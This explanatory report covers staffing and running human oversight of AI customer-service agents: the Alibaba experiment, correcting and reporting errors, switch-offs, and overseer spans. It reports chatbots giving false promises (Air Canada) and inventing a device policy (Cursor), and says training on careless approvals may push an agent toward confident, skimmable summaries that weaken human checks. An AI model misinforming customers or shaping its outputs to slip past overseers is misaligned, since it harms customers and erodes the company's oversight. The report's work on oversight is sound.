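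Even so, some of the drop in effort is probably real, particularly the drop in initiative. A company can respond without settling the cause, by paying a quality bonus for chats that workers take over from the AI agent or by counting a difficult takeover as more than one chat. At Alibaba, helping an angry customer took longer and apparently paid no more.

### The customers nobody helped

The AI agent finished 35% of its matched chats alone. These took about half as long as chats with a person, and the customers were no more likely to come back within a week, yet their ratings were 0.86 points lower. This is almost as large a drop as in the emotional escalations, and it affected four times as many customers. Multiplying the number of chats in each group by its change in rating gives a rough idea of where the damage was. About two-thirds of the total loss came from chats in which nobody stepped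 in, and only 18% came from emotional escalations. (This assumes that the customers who left ratings were typical of their group.)

Even if workers had fully satisfied every customer in an emotional escalation, most of the loss would therefore have remained. An overseer who relies on alerts would not have seen these chats.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the AI agent communicated, since repeat contacts didn't rise. This is plausible because the AI agent and the workers followed the same written procedures, so their solutions should have been similar. Nearly three-quarters of these chats were about payments, and a customer with a payment problem may dislike a correct answer that comes too quickly and sounds scripted.

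But the absence of a repeat contact doesn't prove that the problem was solved. Some customers give up, and others don't discover that an answer was wrong until more than a week later. A company with similar results should read a sample of these chats and check what happened afterwards. If the answers were right, it needs to improve the AI agent's manner. If they were wrong, the low ratings are a sign that the agent is misinforming customers, which is a more serious problem.

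### Better service in the other chats

Workers who supervised the AI agent got slightly higher ratings, by 0.09 points, in the chats they handled entirely themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention. These workers switched away from each of their own chats slightly less often and were away for about six seconds less in total, compared with the usual 213 seconds or so.

The AI agent seems unlikely to have freed enough time to explain this improvement. It finished only about one chat per worker per working day without help, and the number of chats that workers had open at once didn't change. The pay rule may have contributed, since workers had a reason to concentrate on ordinary chats if only those earned a quality bonus. The hourly analysis gives a smaller gain of 0.06 points. The improvement may be real, but a company shouldn't plan its staffing around it.

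Customers with ordinary chats got slightly better service, but those who started with the AI agent had a noticeably worse experience.

### Specialised overseers or mixed roles

Alibaba's workers supervised the AI agent and also handled chats of their own. The alternative is to have some people whose only job is to oversee the agent.

Wang and colleagues expect specialised overseers to notice trouble earlier and to be more willing to step in. But overseers who no longer handle whole chats may gradually lose touch with customers' problems, and they would deal mainly with people the AI agent had already failed. At the example centre, 36 takeovers an hour at five minutes each would keep three people fully occupied, each handling 12 failed conversations an hour for a whole shift. Lu asks who would want that job, and suggests giving overseers extra training, incentives and recognition.

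A mixed role lets workers keep using their skills and serve some ordinary customers. But a worker busy with her own chat may not notice problems in one the AI agent is handling. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither a mixed role nor specialised oversight is better in every respect. Their experiment can't show which is better overall, because it compared a mixed role with having no AI agent and had no group of specialised overseers.

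Mixed work can be unpleasant for other reasons. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a meal delivery company that introduced AI for its chat workers. Those who worked only in chat reported feeling better afterwards, while those who also worked in other channels felt worse. The researchers explain this by saying that the AI changed what workers compared their other tasks with. The study wasn't about overseeing an AI agent, but it is a reason to ask workers about a mixed role before assuming that variety is good for them.

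Rotation seems a sensible compromise, though none of these studies tested it. Each worker would spend part of the shift only on oversight and the rest on her own chats. She could then oversee the AI agent's conversations without distraction, and nobody would have to spend all day with angry customers.

### Other field experiments

Most other field experiments test AI that helps a worker write replies. The worker is already in the conversation, so there is much less need for a takeover. Alibaba used such an assistant before it introduced the AI agent, and *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate field experiment on it. According to Tuck School of Business, the assistant wrote a summary of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, and the worker could send either to the customer. Lu found that this left workers freer to concentrate on what the customer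 needed.

In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, Zhang and Narayandas (2026) studied a company that gave its workers AI reply suggestions on staggered dates in 2021. The experiment covered 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations. With the suggestions, workers replied 22% faster and their messages scored higher for empathy, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. But customers felt hardly any better when they were complaining again about a problem the messages didn't fix, such as repeated delivery failures.

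In the same experiment, when a person took over from a failed chatbot and replied very quickly, customers suspected that they were still talking to the bot. A longer delay improved their mood. It would be better for an overseer to give her name and mention something specific from the conversation than to keep an upset customer waiting on purpose.

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which voice-based AI reduced complaints in a call centre, but speech recognition errors increased both complaints and demand for human agents. As in Alibaba's technical escalations, the customer's problem may be simple, but the software still can't deal with it.

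AI agents look better when the alternative is no service. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports an experiment on a large retail platform in which a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, without hurting ratings or return rates. Alibaba's AI agent was compared with a person. A company can't justify replacing workers by citing gains over no service, because those gains don't show how the AI agent performs compared with the workers.

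*Selling in the Wild* also describes a 2019 experiment in which telling customers early on that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Wang and colleagues don't report what Taobao told its customers, but they note that the AI agent's failed attempts could frustrate customers and make them doubt the identity or competence of whoever was serving them. A company that has to disclose its AI agent could therefore get different results from Alibaba's, and perhaps fewer of its customers would start to wonder mid-chat whether they were talking to a person.

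### What a 2024 system can show

The proportions from August 2024 probably don't apply to current AI agents. Almost two-thirds of the matched chats that Alibaba's agent began ended up with a person, even though the company had given it only standardised issues. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so a newer agent should handle more requests by itself, which would reduce technical escalations in particular. It may also write more naturally, and that could narrow the rating gap in the chats it finishes alone.

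Some evidence suggests that newer models cope more steadily with difficult customers. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested seven AI agents on complaints from simulated customers, then changed the model playing the customers. The stronger agents, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were less affected by the change and treated customers about as fairly as before. But a simulated customer has no money at stake and can't get angry the way a real one can, so these tests don't show what happens when a person takes over from the AI.

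Other findings from the Alibaba experiment depend less on how good the model is. Workers will still respond to how the company pays them, and customers will probably still be harder to satisfy after a long argument with a machine. As AI agents improve, the remaining takeovers may become harder on average. Technical escalations at Alibaba outnumbered emotional ones by five to one. If a better agent had avoided four in five of the technical escalations and none of the emotional ones, the two kinds would have been about equally common. Workers would have stepped in less often, but about half of the chats the software sent them would have come from frustrated customers.

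*Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a registered set of three experiments due to end on 31 October 2026, compares current AI with people more directly. AI and human workers receive inquiries built from prepared scenario cards, which avoids the matching problem because the researchers decide what each customer asks. But hired students play the customers, so the experiments may be more informative about solving problems than about calming people down.

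## Correcting errors and reporting them

People notice many of the AI agent's errors only after the conversation has ended, when it is too late to take over. Suppose the example centre works for a shop that accepts returns for 30 days, and the AI agent starts telling customers they have 60. Once an overseer spots this in one chat, the company has to put things right for that customer, find everyone else who got the same answer, and remove the cause.

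Correcting what a customer was told and fixing the source of the error are separate jobs, often for different people, and a company can easily do one and think it has finished. If an AI agent tells a customer "60 days" because the policy text is wrong, the overseer can apologise and give the right period, but the agent will still misinform the next customer who asks. The errors stop once somebody corrects the text, but customers who have already heard "60 days" will still believe it.

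### Air Canada's bereavement fares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what can happen when a company admits an error without correcting it. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. (The chatbot may not have used a language model, as Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind it was.) The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

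Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,630 and applied for the discount on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline then exchanged emails for months. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and three days later an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words". The employee said Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

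Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The airline had several chances to catch or correct the error. Moffatt also phoned on the day of the chat to ask how big the discount was. A worker who could see the interaction history might have noticed the false promise in time for at least the return flight, which Moffatt booked five days later. By February, an employee had the screenshot and agreed that the answer was misleading, so Air Canada could have settled the matter for about $650. The decision doesn't mention any search for other customers who had received the same answer.

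A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but regulators take a similar view. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is as responsible for its AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers. The CMA also expects "ongoing monitoring and prompt refinement where issues arise", according to *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a summary by the law firm RPC.

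### What the company can undo

| Error | Can the company reverse it? | What else the customer may need |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting the wrong account | Yes, until somebody spends the credit | The credit on the right account |
| Cancelling the wrong subscription | Usually | The old price and start date |
| Refunding a cancelled card | Only if the bank returns the money | A date, then payment by another route |
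| Showing an address to a stranger | No | A warning, and help if somebody misuses it |
| Giving false information | No, but it can correct it | Depends on what the customer did because of it |

Reversing an action can do harm. If the AI agent paid a £60 refund twice and the customer has spent the money, taking back the extra £60 without warning could overdraw her account. The company should tell her first, and write off amounts too small to justify a dispute.

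When an AI agent has told a customer something false, the overseer needs to find out whether the customer has acted on it. Suppose the agent said she had 60 days to return a pair of shoes, when she had 30. She has lost nothing if she learns this an hour after buying them, but if she learns it on day 45, with the shoes still in their box, she has missed the deadline and a correction alone won't help her.

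The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Applied strictly, this principle requires working out what a customer would otherwise have done, which is often guesswork. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at short notice for the full fare, yet it awarded only the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, not the whole cost of the flights. That difference was the discount the chatbot had led Moffatt to expect. For most small promises, the simplest course is likewise to honour what the AI agent said. Exceptions include promises that a customer tricked the agent into making and those that would be unsafe or unlawful to keep.

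The company also has to record the exception on the customer's order. Otherwise a worker or the AI agent will refuse her return on day 45.

### Finding the other customers

Suppose the AI agent gives the wrong return period to 24 customers an hour, or 2% of the centre's conversations. Nobody reports the error for three hours, and the repair takes another five. By then, the agent has misinformed 24 × (3 + 5) = 192 customers, and the company should contact all of them.

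Honouring the 60 days for everyone is probably cheap. If one in ten sends back a £60 pair of shoes late, the shop refunds about £1,150 and gets the shoes back. An error that understated the return period would be harder to notice. If the AI agent had said 14 days, some customers would have kept shoes they could still have returned, and the company might never have heard from them.

The search should go back to when the cause began, which may be long before the first report. Using the log to find every conversation in which the AI agent consulted the faulty policy text is better than searching for "60 days", which will miss chats in which the agent said "two months" or gave a date. A language model can then pick out the conversations that mention a return period, and a person can check the doubtful cases. Some of the 192 may be visitors who never gave a name. For them, the company can put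 a notice on its returns page and honour the promise if they ask.

In Britain, *DISP 1* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) complaints rules, tells financial firms with a recurring problem to establish the scope and severity of the harm, including to customers who haven't complained. The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) describes the usual steps: the firm reviews its past conduct, decides whether it owes customers anything, and provides any remedy without waiting for complaints. These rules don't cover a shoe shop, but it could sensibly follow the same steps.

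### A report that takes fifteen seconds

A correction report records an error by the AI agent, and an overseer with another alert waiting won't file one unless it's quick. If overseers had to fill in a three-minute form for each of the 36 conversations an hour that need a person, the forms would take 108 minutes of staff time every hour, or almost two people's time. If each form took 15 seconds, the total would be nine minutes.

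The overseer fills in only four fields:

| Field | How she fills it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marked turn | Clicks on the message or action | "You have 60 days to return them." |
| Type of error | Picks from a short list | False statement |
| Harm | Picks from a short list | Customer could lose money |
| Right answer | Types a few words, or leaves it blank | 30 days |

The error types could be a false statement, a wrong action, an action the AI agent claimed to have taken but didn't, a missed escalation, poor manner, and "not sure". The software adds everything else from the log, including the customer, the time, the versions of the model and its instructions, the texts the AI agent consulted, and its actions and their results. The form should have no field for the cause, because an overseer usually can't tell whether the policy text was wrong or the AI agent misread it, and a compulsory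 field would mostly collect guesses.

Workers who answer phone calls and emails need the same button, because customers often report an AI agent's error through another channel. The Air Canada employee who read Moffatt's screenshot had all the information needed for a report. Filing a report should also open a separate task to help the customer, which stays open until someone has done so. Otherwise the company may update the chatbot, close the report and forget to pay the refund.

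### From the report to the repair

Someone should sort the error reports and read those about money or safety within minutes. This person merges and counts duplicates, and checks whether the error is a one-off. To check, they can give the AI agent the same conversation up to the marked turn, perhaps 20 times, because a language model may reply differently each time. The test copy must use a dummy payment system so that no money moves. If a wrong answer such as "60 days" appears in 15 of the 20 replies, other customers are almost certainly getting it too.

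The FCA's *Understanding complaints root cause analysis* distinguishes between a symptom and its root cause. In its hypothetical case, a lender's customers complain about receiving missed-payment letters and fees although they missed no payments. Refunding the fees wouldn't stop the letters. Similarly, telling an AI agent never to say "60 days" would leave the faulty policy text in place, and the agent could still say "two months".

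| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The policy text is out of date | Correct it or remove it |
| Two texts contradict each other | Keep the fact in one place |
| The instructions are vague | Reword them |
| The AI agent can do something it shouldn't | Remove the permission in the software |
| The text is right but the AI agent misreads it | Let ordinary software supply the answer, or send the question to a person |

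After the repair, staff should rerun the failed conversation, along with reworded versions and some similar questions that the AI agent used to answer correctly. For example, if the shop allows 60 days to return Christmas presents, the agent should still say so.

Checking whether a repair has fixed an occasional error takes many replays. If the error appeared in a fifth of replies before the repair and the repair did nothing, ten replays in a row would still be clean about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and 20 in a row about 1% of the time. For an error that appears once in 50 replies, it takes about 150 clean replays to bring that chance down to 5%.

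Releasing a corrected version of the AI agent may not help conversations already in progress. If the agent gives 24 wrong answers an hour and each conversation lasts six minutes, two or three live chats will typically be affected at any moment. The agent may repeat the error in these chats because its earlier answer is part of the text it works from, so an overseer should correct them by hand. The software should also record the exact time of the release, which marks the end of the period to search for affected customers.

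The person who filed the report should hear what caused the error and what has changed, or why the answer was right. Overseers who never hear back will probably stop reporting. Managers need to know too. The FCA guidance includes regular reports to senior staff about recurring problems, and records of what those staff decided.

### When to switch something off

Five hours is a long time to let a known error continue. If somebody switches off the AI agent's answers about return periods half an hour after the first report, only 84 people (24 an hour for 3.5 hours) hear the wrong one, 108 fewer to contact. Customers who ask about return periods can then get a fixed message with the correct policy or go to a worker. Six minutes of a worker's time costs £2.40 at £24 an hour, so even sending customers to a worker, the more expensive option, saves money if a wrong answer costs more than that on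 average.

Switching off one function works when the company knows which function is at fault. The company should stop the whole AI agent if the fault could appear in any conversation and cause serious harm, for example if the agent is showing customers one another's data, skipping identity checks or following an outsider's instructions. It should also do so if the agent is making wrong payments and the switch for payments doesn't work. Stopping everything would leave the example centre needing about 120 workers at once, so an intermediate option is useful. If the trouble began with a recent change, the company can go back to the previous version of the agent, although it will lose any good changes made at the same time.

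The overseer on duty should be able to switch off a function without asking anyone, because every hour spent looking for a manager adds 24 people to the list. An unnecessary switch-off costs about £58 an hour in this example, so the company can afford a few. Switching the function back on is less urgent and should wait for the replay test and a second person's agreement.

### Cursor's invented policy

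In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool made by Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched between machines. Some asked customer support and got an email from "Sam", an AI agent, saying this was intended. Sam described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, but Cursor had no such policy.

A user posted about this on Reddit and Hacker News, where others took it for a real policy change. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. The company's correction appeared on Reddit three hours later, according to dev.ua.

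Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, who wrote "We have no such policy" and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He said the company had refunded the developer who raised the matter and now labelled AI-written support emails. The logouts seem to have come from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, and the company fixed it.

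Cursor responded much faster than Air Canada, and it dealt with the bug as well as the false answer. But the first effective report came from a public forum. The AI agent's explanation had also helped hide the bug, because a customer who believes a fault is company policy has no reason to report it. A sudden increase in questions about logouts could have alerted the company sooner, even though each conversation might have looked normal on its own. Customers who had emailed Sam and didn't follow the forum may also have missed the correction on Reddit, and Truell's quoted statements don't mention writing to them.

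### Why few reports don't mean few errors

An error appears in the company's figures only if someone sees it, recognises it and reports it. Suppose overseers open 5% of the conversations in which the AI agent gives the wrong return period, notice the mistake in half of those, and report 60% of the mistakes they notice. They then report only 1.5% of the errors. At 24 errors an hour, that is about one report every three hours.

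An error that misinforms 24 customers and then disappears would leave no report about 70% of the time (0.985²⁴). The AI agent will appear to have improved if overseers have a busy week and report only half as many of the mistakes they notice, and to have got worse if a simpler form leads them to report more. The company can't interpret the trend without knowing how many conversations people read and how many errors they missed, which is a reason to audit randomly chosen conversations as well.

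Reports also give a distorted picture of which errors are common, because people recognise a rude reply more easily than a confident false one. A company that fixes the most reported errors first could spend weeks on the AI agent's tone while the agent keeps giving out wrong deadlines.

Other sources can fill some of the gaps in complaint data. The FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024) praises a small firm with few complaints that looked for potential harm in decisions by the financial ombudsman, letters from the regulator and industry news. It also cites a firm that compared its complaints with social media. The law firm TLT's summary of the review, *FCA updates complaints and root cause analysis good practice guidance*, notes that complaint data at several firms weren't detailed enough to show how vulnerable customers fared. A contact centre could have the same problem if the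 customers least able to recognise an error are also least likely to report one.

### Approvals as training data

Companies can also use overseers' decisions to improve the AI agent. Huffnagle (2026), in *What is human-in-the-loop AI?*, a page from the vendor Parloa, recommends doing this with every correction, override and escalation. This is reasonable if somebody checks the decisions first, because an overseer's correction can be wrong and an escalation may mean only that the customer preferred a person. At Alibaba, workers seem to have offered poorer solutions after customers became angry, so an AI agent trained on those chats might learn to do the same.

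Approvals are riskier as training data because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong. An approver who catches seven lets the other three into the training data as examples of good work. An approver who always clicks yes lets in all ten, and the company's records show no mistakes by the AI agent.

Training on such approvals could also change how the AI agent presents its requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that if a company counts hasty approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Approvers would then check even less, making their approvals even worse training data. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval isn't a reliable sign of a correct action. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't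 measure the effect, so its strength in a contact centre is unknown.

The paper recommends auditing approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. For refunds, a company could train the AI agent only on cases where a second person has checked the order and policy without seeing the first decision. Payment records can confirm that the money arrived, but not that the customer was owed it. The company should not count unreviewed conversations as correct just because nobody objected. It should also check whether the agent's summaries become shorter or more confident after each round of training, and whether approvers miss more errors.

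## How many conversations one person can oversee

An average conversation at the example centre lasts six minutes, so one overseer trying to watch all 120 live conversations would have three seconds for each. At a normal reading speed, she could read about 12 words in that time.

A typical customer-service chat takes about 95 seconds to read, so an overseer who did nothing else could keep up with three or four chats at once, but she could properly follow only one phone call. With more conversations than that, software has to choose what she sees, and her span (the number of live AI conversations she is responsible for) depends on how much work the software's alerts create.

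### The work behind the alerts

The middle alert setting at the example centre produces 87 alerts an hour, about 29 of them justified. Suppose an overseer needs 45 seconds to check an alert and, if it is justified, another six minutes to read the history and finish the case.

| Work | Number an hour | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking alerts | 87 | 45 seconds | 65 minutes |
| Taking over | 28.8 | 6 minutes | 173 minutes |
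| Both | | | 238 minutes |

Four people could do this only if they were busy for 99% of every hour. If the company limits this to 75%, or 45 minutes, it needs 238 ÷ 45 = 5.3 people, so it has to put six on duty. Each then has a span of 20.

Takeovers make up almost three-quarters of the work, so the company should measure their length before it decides how many overseers it needs. If they take eight minutes instead of six, it needs seven people. The calculation leaves out breaks, approval requests and correction reports. It also leaves out the seven conversations an hour that need a person but trigger no alert. Extra overseers won't find those unless they have time to read conversations at random.

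### How long an alert waits

Even with six overseers, several alerts sometimes come at once and one has to wait. Contact centres have long used a formula called Erlang C to work out how often this happens. Let *a* be the amount of work, measured in people who never pause (here 238 ÷ 60 = 3.97), and *n* the number of overseers. The chance that an alert waits is

P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + X), where X = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a).

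With six overseers, X is about 16.0 and the other terms add up to 41.8, so P = 16.0/57.8, or 28%. The average wait over all alerts, including those answered at once, is P × s/(n − a), where *s*, the average work per alert, is 238 ÷ 87 = 2.74 minutes.

| Overseers | Time busy | Alerts that wait | Average wait | Waits over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 13% | 7 seconds | 1% |
| 6 | 66% | 28% | 22 seconds | 6% |
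| 5 | 79% | 54% | 86 seconds | 25% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% | More than an hour | 96% |

Adding a sixth overseer costs £24 an hour and shortens the average wait by about a minute, which is a lot in a six-minute conversation. With four overseers, the queue would grow for most of the shift, and nearly every customer would have left before an overseer opened the alert.

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, that overseers answer them in order, that no customer gives up and that handling times follow an exponential distribution. The mix of quick checks and six-minute takeovers fits that distribution well, but if some takeovers last half an hour, waits will be longer than in the table. Answering the riskiest alerts first shortens the wait for those alerts but lengthens it for the others.

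The table's figures also depend on any free overseer being able to answer any alert. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, a 2021 study of remote supervisors for self-driving cars, points out that a central team turns many separate queues into one. If each of the six overseers had a fixed list of conversations, 66% of alerts would wait, and the average wait would be more than five minutes, because an alert could be waiting for a busy overseer while a colleague was free. Overseers should therefore share one list, and a span of 20 should mean an average of 20 conversations per overseer, not 20 customers assigned to each one.

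Some traffic situations in that study need a supervisor immediately, so it calculates how many supervisors are needed to keep the risk of running short below a chosen limit. A contact centre could plan the same way for customers in distress, because some may wait four minutes even when the average wait is 22 seconds.

### When problems arrive together

A faulty update to the AI agent causes many related problems at once. If it triples the share of conversations that need a person, from 3% to 9%, the same alert fires 141 times an hour, and about 86 of those alerts lead to a takeover. That makes 624 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep ten people continuously busy.

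Six overseers can finish only about 81 of the 141 alerts that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by about one a minute. Ten minutes after the update, a new alert waits more than seven minutes, which is longer than the average conversation.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) studies this problem for remote staff who assist driverless vehicles, where requests can arrive in large batches. It bases staffing on the probability that demand exceeds the staff's capacity. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency in which 147,000 vehicles need a remote driver at once. It estimates that the United States would have 19,072 drivers for them, or about one for every eight vehicles.

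Keeping ten or more overseers on duty in case of a bad update would be wasteful, since ten would be busy only 40% of the time on an ordinary day. Releasing each update to a tenth of conversations first is cheaper. If the error rate triples in that tenth, the total work rises from 238 minutes to 277, which six people can handle. The company should also watch the number of alerts. The example centre normally gets about 22 every 15 minutes, so 35 is a good reason to suspect the latest change and switch it off.

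### Fan-out

Researchers who study people supervising robots have a simpler formula for span. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. The 1 in the formula stands for the robot the person is currently dealing with.

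At the example centre, 7,200 conversation-minutes an hour produce 87 alerts, or one every 83 conversation-minutes. Each alert takes an average of 2.74 minutes of an overseer's time, so fan-out is 83/2.74 + 1, or about 31. That is close to the 30 conversations each person has when four people share 120, the arrangement in which alerts wait more than an hour. A company that planned for 31 conversations per overseer would leave its overseers no slack.

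The formula gives such a high number because it assumes that:

- the conversations are alike and independent;
- they need attention one at a time, so none has to queue;
- the overseer notices at once when one needs her;
- each takes the same effort however many others she has.

*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) adds that the metric ignores false alarms. The calculation above includes the time spent checking them as part of the interaction time. Leaving it out would overstate fan-out at the example centre, giving about 38.

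The assumption about effort is doubtful too. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two probably take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Wood also measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck, but this gave too high a figure because users stepped in earlier, when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot. Similarly, an overseer who doesn't trust the AI agent will open conversations that have no alert, so she will be able to oversee fewer conversations than the formula predicts.

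Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested the assumption that people notice problems at once. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. When the researchers added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula, the predicted capacity in the busier session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. It fell by 36% even when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Most of the waiting time came from people not realising that a drone needed attention.

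The same reductions would lower the example centre's figure from 31 to between 10 and 20. A study of twelve people steering drones is weak evidence about contact centres, but people seem at least as likely to miss a problem in text as on a drone map. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With six overseers, each is busy 66% of the time, just below that level, but with five the figure rises to 79%.

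More recently, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common versions of the fan-out formula in *Fan-Out Revisited* and also found that both overestimated what people achieved. They treat the robot's own ability as an upper limit on the span. The more a person misjudges that ability, the further the actual span falls below the limit.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds the opposite. In its mathematical analysis and simulations, the largest workable team is always at least as big as fan-out. Which result applies may depend on how much harm waiting does. A robot surveying an area loses only time while it waits, so adding another robot can still help, but a customer who waits may leave or act on a wrong answer.

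### Handling several chats at once

An overseer who takes over a chat does the same job as an ordinary chat worker, and there is better evidence on how many chats such a worker can handle. In *When More Is Less*, Goes, Ilk and colleagues (2017) combined a large service company's server logs, chat transcripts and customer surveys. When workers handled more chats at once, customers waited longer between replies and workers solved fewer of their problems. Both effects lowered satisfaction, though by different amounts for different customers.

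Chen, Yang and Fu (2026), in *When Human Multitasking Meets Agentic AI*, found a similar pattern at a Chinese smart-home company where workers shared customer service with AI. To separate the effect of multitasking from other differences between busy and quiet hours, they used short-term changes in how many chats colleagues finished. Each one-unit increase in multitasking delayed replies by 1.7 seconds and lowered a measure of customers' emotion by about 1.1%. These effects are small, and part of the harm came from workers dividing tasks between themselves and the AI less well. Overseers might make the same mistake by taking over conversations that the AI agent could finish and leaving it with those it couldn't.

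According to an industry guide from 2018–19, quoted by CMSWire, a well-trained worker can realistically handle two or three chats at once, although four or more are possible in theory. NICE CXone's *Cognitive Load for Concurrent Chats* describes a staffing simulation that now adjusts a worker's assumed capacity as the number of simultaneous chats rises.

An overseer who runs two takeovers at once will therefore clear her list sooner, but probably with worse results for both customers. These customers are also among those who most need good service, because the AI agent has already failed them. Staffing plans are safer if they assume that each overseer handles one takeover at a time, as the calculation for the example centre does.

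### Watching vehicles from a distance

Experiments with self-driving cars come closest to directly measuring how many systems one person can oversee. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025), 24 people monitored three to nine simulated vehicles. They only had to spot vehicles that might need help, which a separate operator would then handle. They did best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help when the vehicle didn't need it.

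According to the study's abstract, participants could cope with nine vehicles for a while without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Because these accounts conflict, five to seven is the safer estimate.

These numbers don't carry over directly, because each simulated vehicle had a problem about every ten minutes. Six vehicles produced about 36 problems an hour, as many as all 120 conversations at the example centre. If the number of problems sets the limit, it is reasonable for one person to oversee many more than six conversations. But a stopped car is easy to see, and each vehicle had a timer showing how long it had been standing still. A false promise about a refund is harder to notice because it looks like any other sentence.

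The vehicles also signalled when they needed help. In a second paper on the experiment, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), Bogg and Birrell report that participants sent help in 92% of the cases where a vehicle requested it, and left the vehicle alone in 94% of the cases where it didn't. This works well as long as the machine detects its own problem. Someone overseeing many conversations relies on the same kind of signal, but an AI agent won't send one when it is wrong with high confidence.

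### The spans that companies state

Suppliers of contact-centre software give very different figures. Foroudian (2026), in *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers*, describes a product from the speech-software company Sanas that lets one person oversee up to four AI phone calls and guide the AI or take over. With four calls per person, the example centre would need 30 overseers. Each would get an alert about every 20 minutes and could listen to calls for most of the time between alerts, but only one call at a time. Four is a cautious number, but it is the product's limit and does not measure how many errors people catch.

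Observe.AI's *Supervisor Agent* advertises a supervision ratio of 1:50 but gives no evidence for it. That product monitors calls handled by human workers, who can correct many of their own mistakes and ask for help. Other suppliers give no number. Cresta's product lets supervisors monitor "multiple" conversations, according to Customer Service Manager's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center to Bridge Humans and AI*.

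Driverless taxis can have even higher ratios, but these are hard to compare with ratios in contact centres. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. These assistants answer questions that the vehicles send them, rather than monitoring the vehicles continuously. Rides are also longer than chats. With more than 400,000 rides a week, Waymo's assistants have up to 1.8 minutes for each ride, while six overseers at the example centre have 18 seconds for each conversation.

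| Source | What the person does | Number per person |
|---|---|---|
| CMSWire | Writes every reply in a chat | 2 or 3 chats |
| Foroudian, on Sanas | Oversees AI calls and takes over | Up to 4 calls |
| Bogg and Birrell | Watches vehicles and passes on problems | 5 to 7 vehicles |
| Example centre (calculated) | Answers alerts and takes over | 20 conversations |
| Waymo | Answers requests from vehicles | About 43 vehicles |
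| Observe.AI | Supervises human workers with alerts | 50 workers |

The numbers rise mainly because the person does less for each conversation or vehicle. A ratio is therefore meaningless without figures for how often the AI needs help and how long each case takes. Companies may not want to reveal these figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. A contact centre buying oversight software should insist on these figures from an existing customer, along with how long alerts waited and how many problems nobody caught.

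### Other duties and targets

Six overseers at the example centre are free for a third of the time. To keep alerts from waiting, it is better to fill that time with work they can drop at once, such as reading random conversations or checking correction reports, than with customers of their own. If customers take up all their free time, every alert waits, instead of 28% of them. If the company still wants overseers to serve customers, it should keep some of the team free at all times and count only those people when it calculates waits.

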